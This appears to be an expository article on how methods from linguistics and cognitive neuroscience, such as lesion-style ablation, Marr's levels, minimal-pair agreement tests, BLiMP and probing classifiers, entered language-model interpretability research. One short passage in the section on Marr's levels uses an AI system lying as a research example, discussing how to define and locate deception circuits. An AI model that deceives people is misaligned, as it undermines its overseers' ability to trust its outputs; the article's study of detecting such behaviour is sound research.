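# How methods from linguistics and cognitive neuroscience entered AI interpretability research

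## Language models, brains and the methods used to study them

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model does by examining what happens inside it. Many of its methods resemble ones that linguists, psychologists and neuroscientists had already developed to study people and brains. Linguists compare sentences that differ in a single word, and neurologists study what a patient can no longer do after damage to one region of the brain. Interpretability researchers use both methods on language models, and some say where they got the idea. Two communities do most of this work, one with roots in computational linguistics and one that formed around AI safety.

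### From text to a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "She poured milk into her", a decent model gives "coffee" a high probability and "piano" a very low one. (Strictly speaking the units are tokens, which may be pieces of words, but "word" will do here.)

The model first looks up each word in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many units, and a typical unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, then slightly adjusts every weight to make that word more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations,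 which are the values the units take as the model processes a text, change from one input to the next.

At the end the model computes a score *s* for each word and turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(word *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. If the vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

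All this leaves open how earlier words influence the prediction. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries a running state along. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described a simple version. After each word, the program copies the activations of the middle ("hidden") layer into a set of context units. At the next word, the hidden layer receives the new word together with that copy:

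*h*ₜ = *f*(*W x*ₜ + *U h*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the vector for the current word, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the previous word, *W* and *U* are tables of weights, and *f* squashes each result into a fixed range. Because *h*ₜ₋₁ depends on the state before it, some trace of the whole sentence can survive, but in practice it tends to fade. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a separate memory vector and a set of gates. The gates are small learned functions with values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the memory to keep, how much new material to write and how much to pass on. If the "keep" gate stays near 1 and the "write" gate near 0, a value can stay in memory almost unchanged over a long clause.

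The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which underlies today's large language models, keeps a vector for every word position instead of a running state of this kind. In each layer, attention heads calculate how relevant the other positions are (only the earlier ones in models that generate text) and bring in a weighted mix of information from them. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The heads and the feed-forward network add their outputs to the position's existing vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Its final value is therefore the sum of the original word vector and all these outputs, so researchers can examine or remove the contribution of a single component.

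### Full access, little understanding

The people who build such a model know everything in this description. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, still call neural networks black boxes, even when every weight and operation is open to view. A person cannot tell from inspecting the numbers what knowledge they hold or what procedure they carry out. Elman made a similar complaint in 1991 about the habit of crediting networks with "implicit" rules. He wrote that people usually mean the mapping from input to output is complicated or unknown, which describes our own failure to understand the mechanism.

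Neuroscientists have long been in a similar position. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of the tiny worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its neurons and the connections between them, but the map alone did not explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. The weights of a language model are also a complete wiring diagram, with billions of entries.

Davies and Khakzar extend the comparison to the history of psychology. Behaviourists, who dominated the field in the 1950s, held that stimulus and response were enough to explain what people do. They struggled to explain language learning and working memory, and in the "cognitive revolution" of the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and the processes that act on them. Davies and Khakzar argue that most deep learning research is still behaviourist and that interpretability could bring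 a similar change. The parallel is loose, because behaviourists rejected the study of internal processes on principle, whereas many machine-learning researchers probably rely on test scores because they are easy to get. Davies and Khakzar treat the study of behaviour and the study of internals as complementary.

Brains and networks differ most in what an experimenter can do to them. An electrode records a small number of neurons, and a brain scanner combines the activity of a great many. A researcher can't present the same sentence twice to a brain in the same state, because the first presentation changes the brain. In a network, a researcher can record every unit, alter any of them and run the same input again. Any change in the output then comes from the alteration, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware.

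Researchers can choose which part of a model to damage and repeat the experiment on identical copies, whereas a neurologist gets one lesion per patient, in a place that nobody chose for scientific reasons. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that locate objects in images. They removed 5, 15, 30 or 50 per cent of the weights in a chosen component, and at each level they tried 100 random selections of weights, always on a copy of the same trained model.

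Researchers can also disable part of a model in several ways. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the common ones: setting the activations to zero, replacing them with their average over many inputs, adding random noise, or substituting the values that the same units took on a different input. Surgery has a counterpart to the first method but hardly any to the others.

A method can be useful for studying both networks and brains, but that does not make a network a good model of a brain. Elman counted direct inspection as an advantage of artificial systems, but added that the mechanism found in them need not be the one that human listeners use. Findings about one may therefore not apply to the other.

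### Marr's three levels

Someone who asks "How does it work?" may want any of several kinds of explanation. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three, and brain scientists now widely use his scheme. Zhonghao He and colleagues explain it with a supermarket cash register, then apply it to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the boy runs", "the boys run").

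| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute? | Addition | It completes sentences grammatically |
| Algorithmic | By what steps, on what representations? | Decimal digits, added from the right, with carrying | It locates the subject, identifies its number, then picks the matching verb form |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Gears or silicon circuits | A particular set of units that encode the subject's number |

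The levels are partly independent. A mechanical cash register and an electronic one can run the same algorithm, and a register that used Roman numerals would need a different algorithm but would still add. For a trained network, "implementation" usually means the units, layers and attention heads rather than the chips it runs on.

Davies and Khakzar point out that the scheme is easy to apply to a trained network in an uninformative way. One can call the vectors the representations and the sequence of matrix multiplications the algorithm, but this is true of every network. An informative answer at the middle level has to specify what the vectors represent and which steps use them, and linguistics helps with both. Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2025), in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, argue that without linguistics researchers would find it harder to form hypotheses about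 how models process language, and would lack the terms to describe many of the patterns they observe. For example, the claim that certain units track "the number of the subject" depends on the grammatical concepts of number and subject.

In 2024 He and colleagues judged that most interpretability work dealt with implementation, some with algorithms and rather little with the computational level. Their main example is deception. Researchers have to define what would count as lying for an AI system, and as succeeding at it, before they look for the circuit that makes a model lie. Otherwise they may well find units that respond to false statements but be unable to tell whether those units are involved in deception.

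### Traffic before modern AI

For much of the 1980s and 1990s, neural network research and the study of the mind were hardly separate fields. Psychologists and language researchers built small neural networks as theories of the mind, and some damaged them on purpose to imitate brain injury. Elman, for example, worked at the Center for Research in Language in San Diego and published his 1990 paper in the journal *Cognitive Science*.

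One of the experiments in that paper looks strikingly like later interpretability research. Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs, and trained a recurrent network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word. Each word's input vector had a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, so nothing in the input marked "cat" as more similar to "mouse" than to "smash". Predicting the exact next word was impossible, since many continuations were allowed, but the network's outputs came close to the true frequencies of the possible successors. (The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.)

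Elman then froze the weights, ran all 27,354 words through the network again and saved the hidden activations for each. He averaged the activations for each distinct word, which gave 29 vectors. He then applied hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar items first. He had not given the network any word categories, but the tree separated verbs from nouns. Among the nouns, it separated animate things from inanimate ones, and humans from animals. It grouped the verbs by whether they took a direct object.

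In a follow-up test, Elman replaced "man" everywhere with an invented word, "zog", without training the network further. "Zog" appeared in the tree where "man" had been. Elman took this as a sign that context supplies an important part of a word's meaning. But a footnote in the same paper reports a warning from Tony Plate that applies strongly here. The hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same kinds of words. Averaging over contexts could therefore produce neat clusters even in a network that had learned nothing. The footnote proposes clustering the individual occurrences instead and checking that each lies closer to other occurrences of the same word than to those of different words.

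Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had also applied cluster analysis to a network with Elman's architecture. They trained the network on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that its hidden patterns held information about the whole path through the string so far, to the extent that it mattered for prediction.

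By 1991 Elman had grown dissatisfied with clustering, which shows which internal states are similar but reveals little about how the state changes from word to word. He turned to principal component analysis, which rotates the axes of the activation space so that the first lies along the direction in which the activations vary most, the second along the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. His new network had 70 hidden units and had learned a grammar with relative clauses. Elman gave it two sentences that were not in its training data, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The network's states for the two sentences differed along the second component throughout the shared words "who boys chase" and converged after the main verb. One direction in the activation space therefore encoded whether the main subject was singular or plural for as long as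 the grammar required it. Elman noted that the analysis might give an incomplete picture because it is linear and the network is not.

The word "ablation" had entered AI earlier, from biology, where it means removing tissue to find out what the tissue does. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) traces that practice back more than two hundred years. Hütten and colleagues credit Allen Newell, a founder of AI, with bringing the term to technical systems. Newell used it in a tutorial on speech-understanding programs for a 1974 symposium. Those programs combined several sources of knowledge, and engineers often could not tell how much each source added to the result, even though they had designed it. Removing one and measuring the drop in performance was a practical way to find out. The method works only if the rest of the system keeps running, because a program that crashes whenever a part is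 missing shows the same loss for every part.

The term "ablation" later changed meaning in machine learning. According to Hütten and colleagues, an "ablation study" is now often an experiment that changes or removes a component before training, to justify a new design. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) returned to the neuroscience approach and asked whether damaging an already trained network could reveal how it organises what it has learned.

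### Borrowing and parallel invention

When a method in one field resembles a method in another, either someone carried it across or people in both fields arrived at it separately. Resemblance alone does not show which happened. A case counts as a documented borrowing if there is a citation to the older work, a person who worked in both fields, or a statement by the authors about where the idea came from. Otherwise, it counts as parallel invention.

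The neuroscientific origin of Hütten and colleagues' ablation method is well documented. They write that ablation studies in neuroscience inspired it and cite Meyes and colleagues as its pioneers, and Tobias Meisen is an author of both papers. *Causal Abstraction* provides weaker evidence of borrowing. It describes lesion studies in neuroscience and then notes that such interventions are called ablations in mechanistic interpretability. This comparison shows what the two practices have in common, but it does not establish that the people who first zeroed out activations in a language model had lesion studies in mind.

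An idea can be borrowed from one source and still be independent of similar proposals. He and colleagues took their three levels from Marr and cite him for it. While they were preparing their manuscript, Vilas and colleagues released a paper that also recommended Marr's levels to interpretability researchers. He and colleagues describe it in a footnote as concurrent work, and the two groups seem to have proposed using Marr's levels in interpretability independently.

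A verdict of either borrowing or parallel invention can be wrong, because authors sometimes add a citation to a well-known predecessor after the work is finished, and they often leave out ideas that everyone with their training takes for granted. Parallel invention is the less certain verdict because it rests on finding no evidence of borrowing, and a single interview or acknowledgement could overturn it.

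## Minimal pairs: the subject-verb agreement test

Around 2016, researchers began to test neural language models with pairs of sentences that differ by one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. The materials and much of the reasoning came from linguistics and psycholinguistics. This is the simplest of the borrowed methods because it uses only a model's output, but researchers still disagree about what it means when a model passes.

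### Acceptability judgements and slips of the tongue

Linguists who study grammar rely heavily on acceptability judgements. They ask native speakers, or judge for themselves, whether a string of words sounds like a possible sentence of the language. A single judgement is hard to interpret, since a sentence may sound odd because it is long, contains a rare word or describes something absurd. Linguists therefore compare two sentences that are as alike as possible. "The cats annoy Tim" sounds fine and "\*The cats annoys Tim" does not (the asterisk marks an unacceptable sentence). Only the verb's ending differs, so it must be responsible. The two sentences form a minimal pair, a term also used for words such as "bat" and "pat", which differ in one sound.

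A present-tense English verb agrees in number with the main noun of its subject, however many words stand between them. In "The key to the cabinets is on the table", the verb must match "key", although "cabinets" is nearer. Speakers sometimes say "The key to the cabinets are on the table" instead. Psycholinguists call this error agreement attraction, and the misleading noun an attractor. Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller studied these errors in 1991 by having speakers repeat the beginning of a sentence and then finish it. Plural attractors cause many more errors than singular ones, so errors like "The keys to the cabinet is" are much rarer. People who make these errors still know the rule, so a model that makes similar errors may still have learned the rule too.

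### The test on a language model

To run the test, a researcher gives the model the words "The key to the cabinets" and reads its probabilities for the next word. Suppose "is" gets 1/8, "are" gets 1/32, and other words such as "was" and "in" get the rest. The model passes because "is" has a higher probability than "are". The size of the gap does not matter, and a model that chose at random between the two would pass half the time.

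Researchers often express the same result as surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *P*(*w* | preceding words)

Here "is" has a surprisal of 3 bits and "are" has 5 bits, and a model passes when the correct verb has the lower surprisal. Psycholinguists had already linked surprisal to human behaviour. In 2001 John Hale proposed it as a measure of how hard a word is to process. In 2008 Roger Levy showed that it equals the amount by which a word makes an ideal reader revise their beliefs about the sentence's structure. If reading time rises in proportion to surprisal, halving a word's probability should add the same delay whether the word was likely or unlikely. Reading experiments have largely supported this. Besides counting passes, researchers can therefore compare a model's surprisal at a verb with the time people spend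 reading it.

The surprisals of the words in a sentence also add up to the surprisal of the whole sentence, so the test still works when the two sentences differ somewhere other than at the verb.

### LSTMs and Wikipedia sentences

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used agreement attraction to test neural networks. They cite Bock and Miller's work, and they modelled one of their training tasks on how linguists collect judgements. Linzen and Dupoux worked at a Paris laboratory for cognitive science and psycholinguistics, so both citations and affiliations document the borrowing. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count the paper among the earliest in NLP interpretability, a community that grew out of computational linguistics and later gathered around the BlackboxNLP workshop.

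Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and cut each one off just before a present-tense verb. They trained on only 9 per cent of them and kept 90 per cent for testing, so that rare constructions would appear often enough to measure. Their main network was an LSTM with 50 hidden units. They tried four training objectives, and the important contrast is between number prediction and language modelling. In number prediction, they trained the network to output the number of the upcoming verb, such as "plural" after "The keys to the cabinet". In language modelling, they trained it only to predict the next word, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural forms of the verb.

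The number-prediction network chose wrongly in 0.83 per cent of the test sentences and the language model in 6.78 per cent. Both figures are less impressive when compared with a baseline network, which was also trained on number prediction but received only the common nouns of each sentence and made 4.2 per cent errors. Most Wikipedia sentences are easy, often because the subject is right next to its verb.

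Attractors made the task much harder. The number-prediction network's error rate was 4.1 per cent with one attractor and 17.6 per cent with four. The language model got 32.6 per cent of a sample of one-attractor sentences wrong, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Linzen and colleagues thought their language model might be too small, so they also tested a Google model with just over a billion parameters. It still got 28.5 per cent of the one-attractor sample wrong.

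The errors were only partly like human ones. The number-prediction LSTM did somewhat worse with plural attractors than with singular ones, but the difference was much smaller than in people. The network also depended heavily on small grammatical words. For relative clauses containing an attractor, its error rate was 9.9 per cent when the clause began with a word such as "that", but 25 per cent when the word was missing, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are…".

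Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network could not learn agreement from next-word prediction alone and needed direct training on grammar. Within two years, Linzen helped overturn this conclusion.

### Nonsense sentences and Italian speakers

A network can sometimes choose the right verb without using grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it may favour "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), by Gulordava, Bojanowski, Linzen and colleagues, removed this cue by making the sentences meaningless. The idea came from Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense.

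They took real sentences and replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The network still had to give "finds" a higher probability than "find". At least three words separated the two words that had to agree.

The LSTMs had learned only to predict the next word, from Wikipedia text in Italian, English, Hebrew or Russian. In Italian they chose correctly in 92.1 per cent of the original sentences and 85.5 per cent of the nonsense ones. Italian speakers who did the same task online scored 94.5 and 88.4 per cent, so the loss of meaning lowered their accuracy about as much as it lowered the networks'. People and the model also made some of the same mistakes. The intended reading of one nonsense phrase was "truly pedestrian orchard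 of rules", but both attached "pedestrian" to "rules" and gave the adjective the wrong number.

The network was least accurate in English, at 81.0 per cent on original sentences and 74.1 per cent on nonsense ones, though the English set had only 41 original sentences. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that English gives a network less to learn from, because its words have few endings and many words can be either nouns or verbs.

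They also ran their English model on the 2016 test sentences. It did far better than the earlier language models and came close to the network that had been trained directly on number. They attributed the improvement to careful tuning but could not say which differences mattered. The 2016 failure had therefore come from the particular networks, not from next-word prediction itself. This is a good reason to be cautious about inferring from a few models what a training method cannot teach.

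### BLiMP

Agreement is a small part of grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) covers more of it, with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each across 12 areas of English grammar. Linguists wrote sentence templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Paid participants then judged a sample of the pairs. Individuals chose the sentence meant to be grammatical 88.6 per cent of the time, and the majority of 20 judges did so 96.4 per cent of the time.

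The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50. The 5-gram model uses only how often sequences of up to five words occur. GPT-2 is a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" that normally need a negation or something like it ("\*The truck has ever tipped over"). Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. "Which bikes is John fixing?" is grammatical, but "\*Which is John fixing bikes?" is not.

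| Area | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3 | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Agreement of "himself", "themselves" etc. | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Islands | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 12 areas | 61.2 | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 was close to human level on agreement overall, but its accuracy fell by 22 points when an attractor intervened. Warstadt and colleagues also warn against reading a good score as proof of human-like knowledge. Their example is the link between a question word and the gap it leaves, as in "what many waiters find", where nothing follows "find". The models generally passed when the bad sentence lacked a gap it needed, and failed when it had a gap it should not have. A model that had learned this dependency should pass both kinds of test.

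BLiMP quickly became standard, and general test suites such as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) adopted it. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety of structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged implausible sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that both members of a pair are equally odd, so the oddness cannot explain why one has a higher probability.

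### Does the choice of verb matter?

That argument, like every minimal-pair test, depends on the two sentences differing only in the grammatical property under study. A researcher who tests only "is" and "are" also has to assume that the result would hold for other verbs. An early sign that it might not came in 2018, when Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen noticed that recurrent networks gave "be" the right number more often than "swim", and suggested that this was because "be" is more common.

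Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, worked out what this does to the scores. Their example, with some invented numbers added, goes as follows. After "The keys to the cabinet", only four verb forms are possible, and the model gives them these probabilities:

| Verb | Correct form | Wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.6 | is: 0.1 |
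| exist | exist: 0.1 | exists: 0.2 |

The model scores 1 on a test that uses only "be". If both verbs count equally, it scores 0.5, because it gets "exist" wrong. If it wrote the next word itself, it would produce a correct form with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Newman and colleagues argue that the last two figures measure different things, neither of which the usual test measures. The equal-weight score shows whether the model can apply the rule to any verb, and the probability-weighted score shows how often its own writing would be correct.

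They compiled a list of 3,562 verbs, of which about 1,000 were usable for each model, and tested GPT-2 and three models of the BERT family, which fill in a missing word using the text on both sides. On the BLiMP agreement templates, GPT-2 scored 0.91 with the original verbs and 0.75 with all verbs weighted equally. Scores fell by up to 40 per cent on verbs to which a model assigned a very low probability in the context. Part of GPT-2's drop may be an artefact, because it uses only the words to the left. After "The officer", the word "experience" could be a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming", rather than a badly inflected verb. This cannot account for the whole effect, because the BERT models use both sides and their scores also fell.

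A small set of common verbs had therefore inflated the models' scores. The models mostly got agreement right for the verbs they were likely to use, but they had not learned it as a rule that applies equally to every verb.

### Probability and grammaticality

The test also assumes that a higher probability for the grammatical sentence reveals knowledge of grammar. On the face of it, this is doubtful, because "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was grammatical but extremely improbable when Chomsky made it up.

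Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out when the inference is sound. Levy is one of the group. They treat each sentence as an attempt to express a message, an attempt that usually succeeds but occasionally contains an error. The probability of a grammatical sentence *s* is then roughly the probability of its message *m*:

*P*(*s*) ≈ *P*(*m*)

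An ungrammatical sentence *s*′ that is one error away has the probability

*P*(*s*′) ≈ *ε* · *A* · *P*(*m*)

where *ε* is the small chance of an error. *A* allows for the number of different errors a writer could make, and for how likely *m* is compared with other messages that a single error could turn into *s*′. Dividing one equation by the other gives

*P*(*s*) / *P*(*s*′) ≈ 1 / (*ε* · *A*)

The two sentences in a well-matched pair convey the same message, so the difference between their probabilities mainly reflects the grammatical error. Comparing the probabilities can therefore provide evidence about grammar, even though neither does so alone.

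The test goes wrong when *A* is large. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people write about one moon far more often than about several. Suppose they write about one moon 2,000 times as often, and mistakenly write "emerge" for "emerges" once in 1,000 of those sentences. "The moon emerge" would then be twice as common as "The moons emerge", and a model that had learned the statistics of English perfectly would fail the pair.

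Hu and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the probabilities of the good and bad sentences in a pair rose and fell together, but less closely when the two differed more in meaning. The difference between the two probabilities also correlated with the difference between human acceptability ratings. In English, this correlation weakened as the sentences in a pair grew less similar. There was no clear sign of that in Chinese, perhaps because the Chinese pairs varied less in similarity.

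Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther had argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, since people can judge a sentence on its own. Hu and colleagues agree that no such threshold exists. When they mixed all the sentences together, a randomly drawn grammatical sentence outscored a randomly drawn ungrammatical one at most 75 per cent of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. On matched pairs, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. This overlap in the mixed set was Hu and colleagues' last prediction, because the sentences in it express messages that vary enormously in probability.

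This seems to answer the demand for a threshold well, but it answers the point about people less well. A model may follow the statistics of well-formed text very closely and still have nothing inside it that corresponds to judging a single sentence "grammatical".

### Asking the model instead

Another way to test a model is to ask it about the sentence in a prompt. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared this with measuring probabilities directly. In the direct test, they gave the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. In the prompted test, they added a question such as "What word is most likely to come next?" and compared the probabilities of the same two words as answers. They made the same comparison with whole sentences, using prompts that asked whether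 a sentence was good English or which of two was better.

Across six models from OpenAI and Google, the direct measurement nearly always gave the best score. Where the models scored above chance, they were better at choosing between two sentences than at judging one alone. Their answers also agreed less with the direct measurement the further the task was from plain next-word prediction.

To answer such a question, a model must correctly interpret "good English" and report on its own predictions. Hu and Levy compare this with linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They conclude that a wrong answer to a question about grammar is weak evidence that the model lacks the grammar. The models were early by present standards, and current chatbots may well answer these questions much better, but a wrong answer could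 still result from either missing grammar or a failure to interpret the question or report the prediction.

The direct method's practical drawback is that it needs access to a model's probabilities. OpenAI still let outsiders look up the probability of any word they chose in some of its models, but it ended this access for one of them two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

### Minimal pairs in 2025 and 2026

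Recent work has mostly moved beyond English. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 128,000 agreement pairs in 101 languages from annotated text and tested 42 models. Scores depended strongly on the model's size and on how much of the language its training data contained. Further training after the initial next-word training sometimes lowered scores.

When pairs are generated automatically, the "wrong" sentence may again turn out to be grammatical. In Turkish, a plural subject can take either a singular or a plural verb, and the singular is more common. A model that gave the singular verb a higher probability would fail the pair even though it had followed Turkish usage. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted how often subjects and verbs agree in number in each language. When the subject came first, plural subjects took plural verbs 98.9 per cent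 of the time in Dutch and 16.1 per cent in Turkish.

Agreement is no longer much of a challenge for models in well-documented languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes MultiBLiMP as fairly simple, because models with only 125 million parameters average 95.8 per cent across European languages. Negative polarity items are harder. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested them with over 12,000 pairs in 33 languages, and all 12 multilingual models scored between 98 and 99.1 per cent in English, but between 78.4 and 97.8 per cent in Czech.

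In the BLiMP paper, Warstadt and colleagues extrapolated from the learning curves of their LSTM and another early model to estimate that these would need well over 10²⁰ tokens of text to reach human level on polarity items and islands. Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 99.1 per cent on the English polarity pairs, belongs to a family of models that Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, less than a millionth of that amount. The architectures and test sentences differ, so this does not refute the estimate for the older networks, but the estimate was a poor guide to what later models would need.

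At scores this high, faults in the test start to matter. Güven and colleagues asked speakers of 17 languages to check samples of the pairs, and in 9.6 per cent of judgements the speakers said a pair lacked the intended contrast. In English the figure was 30 per cent. The rate for the whole set was probably lower, because the samples deliberately included pairs on which the models had done worst. The researchers then corrected or removed the faulty items. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download, with at most 70 billion parameters. The scores therefore do not cover the strongest systems of 2026, though in English there is little room left for improvement.

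These scores don't show how a model arrives at the right verb. Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes tests of inputs and outputs alone. But researchers also study what happens inside the model. Linzen and colleagues already looked for single units that track the number of the subject, and researchers now often use minimal pairs as the two inputs in experiments that alter a model's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such work, concludes that models seem to reuse the same internal machinery for some kinds of grammar, but that this machinery depends on how frequent words and constructions are. This fits what Newman and colleagues found in behavioral tests with rare verbs.

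## Probing: from reading brain scans to reading activations

A language model that ranks "is" above "are" after "The key to the cabinets" must keep some trace of the singular "key" in its activations until it predicts the verb. To look for such traces, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as grammatical number from the activations alone. When the first probes for language models appeared in 2016, neuroscientists had been training similar classifiers on brain scans for over a decade. They had also learned that a classifier can find information the brain may never use, which is the main difficulty with the method.

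### Telling chairs from shoes in a brain scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks a few millimetres wide, and records one number for each voxel every few seconds. In the 1990s researchers mostly looked for the voxels with the highest numbers. They found two areas on the underside of the temporal lobe, one that responds most to faces and another that responds most to places. Some researchers concluded that each area was a specialised module.

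Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, suspected that the weaker responses carried information too. They scanned six people who looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. They split each person's twelve runs into even-numbered and odd-numbered halves. For each category, they computed one pattern per half, a list of voxel responses with each voxel's average across all categories subtracted.

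To tell chairs from shoes, they checked whether the even-run pattern for chairs correlated more strongly with the odd-run pattern for chairs than with the odd-run pattern for shoes. If it did, the comparison counted as correct. They got 96 per cent of comparisons right, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and made no errors for faces, houses or nonsense images.

Haxby and colleagues then excluded every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories in a comparison, and accuracy fell only to 94 per cent. Within the small region that responded most to faces, accuracy was 83 per cent, and better than chance for everything except shoes. They concluded that representations of objects are spread widely across the cortex, and that the "face area" is part of a larger system. Simple features of the photographs, such as brightness, probably don't explain the result, because in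 data from an earlier study the patterns for photographs of houses, faces and chairs matched those for line drawings of the same things.

This approach is called multivoxel (or multivariate) pattern analysis, or MVPA. Many later studies replaced the correlations with a machine learning classifier, as Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) explain in *Decoding the Brain*. With *N* voxels, each scan is a point in an *N*-dimensional space, and a linear classifier uses a flat boundary to separate two categories. Researchers fit the boundary to part of the data and test it on the rest, because it can fit noise in the data it was fitted to.

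### The same recipe on a network

A probe for a language model follows nearly the same steps:

| Step | Brain scan | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Label the inputs | Pictures: "face", "chair" | Words in sentences: "noun", "verb" |
| Record activity | Voxel responses to each picture | Activations at each word |
| Choose where to look | A region of cortex | A layer |
| Train a classifier on part of the data | Voxel pattern → category | Activation vector → part of speech |
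| Test it on the rest | Accuracy against guessing | Accuracy against guessing |

The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. A linear probe takes the activation vector *h* at a word, multiplies it by a table of weights *A* and adds a constant for each label:

scores = *A h* + *b*

The probe then turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that a language model uses to predict the next word. With 45 parts of speech and activation vectors of 1,024 numbers, *A* has 46,080 entries, and training adjusts only these and the 45 constants in *b*. Some researchers instead use a small neural network with a hidden layer, which can also draw curved boundaries.

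The biggest practical difference is the amount of data. Each of Haxby's participants saw 96 blocks of pictures, whereas a standard collection of parsed English newspaper text has almost 40,000 training sentences. Researchers who probe language models can therefore train much larger classifiers, but a larger classifier can learn more of the task itself, rather than relying on what the language model has already encoded.

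### Who had the idea first?

Several groups began to probe neural networks in 2016. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) examined sentence vectors, which represent a whole sentence as one list of numbers. They built sets of sentences so that a simple classifier could test for one specific kind of information about meaning. Ettinger and Resnik worked in linguistics and Elgohary in computer science. The careful choice of sentences looks like a habit from linguistics, though they may also have had brain decoding in mind.

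Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to recover basic properties of a sentence, such as its length, from its vector. They compared their method with studies of word vectors and of hidden units, including Elman's from 1991. They objected that the methods used to study hidden units depend on the particular model, while a prediction task works on any sentence vector. Their approach descends from early neural network research and computational linguistics.

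Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who came from deep learning, put linear probes on the layers of image-recognition networks. They found that the probes could separate object categories more easily in deeper layers. Dieuwke Hupkes, Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema in Amsterdam called their probes "diagnostic classifiers". They trained networks to work out nested sums, then tested whether the hidden states held the intermediate results that a particular method of calculation would require. Their group also studied human cognition, so they may have been among the likeliest of these researchers to know the brain-decoding literature, but that is not evidence that they took the method from it.

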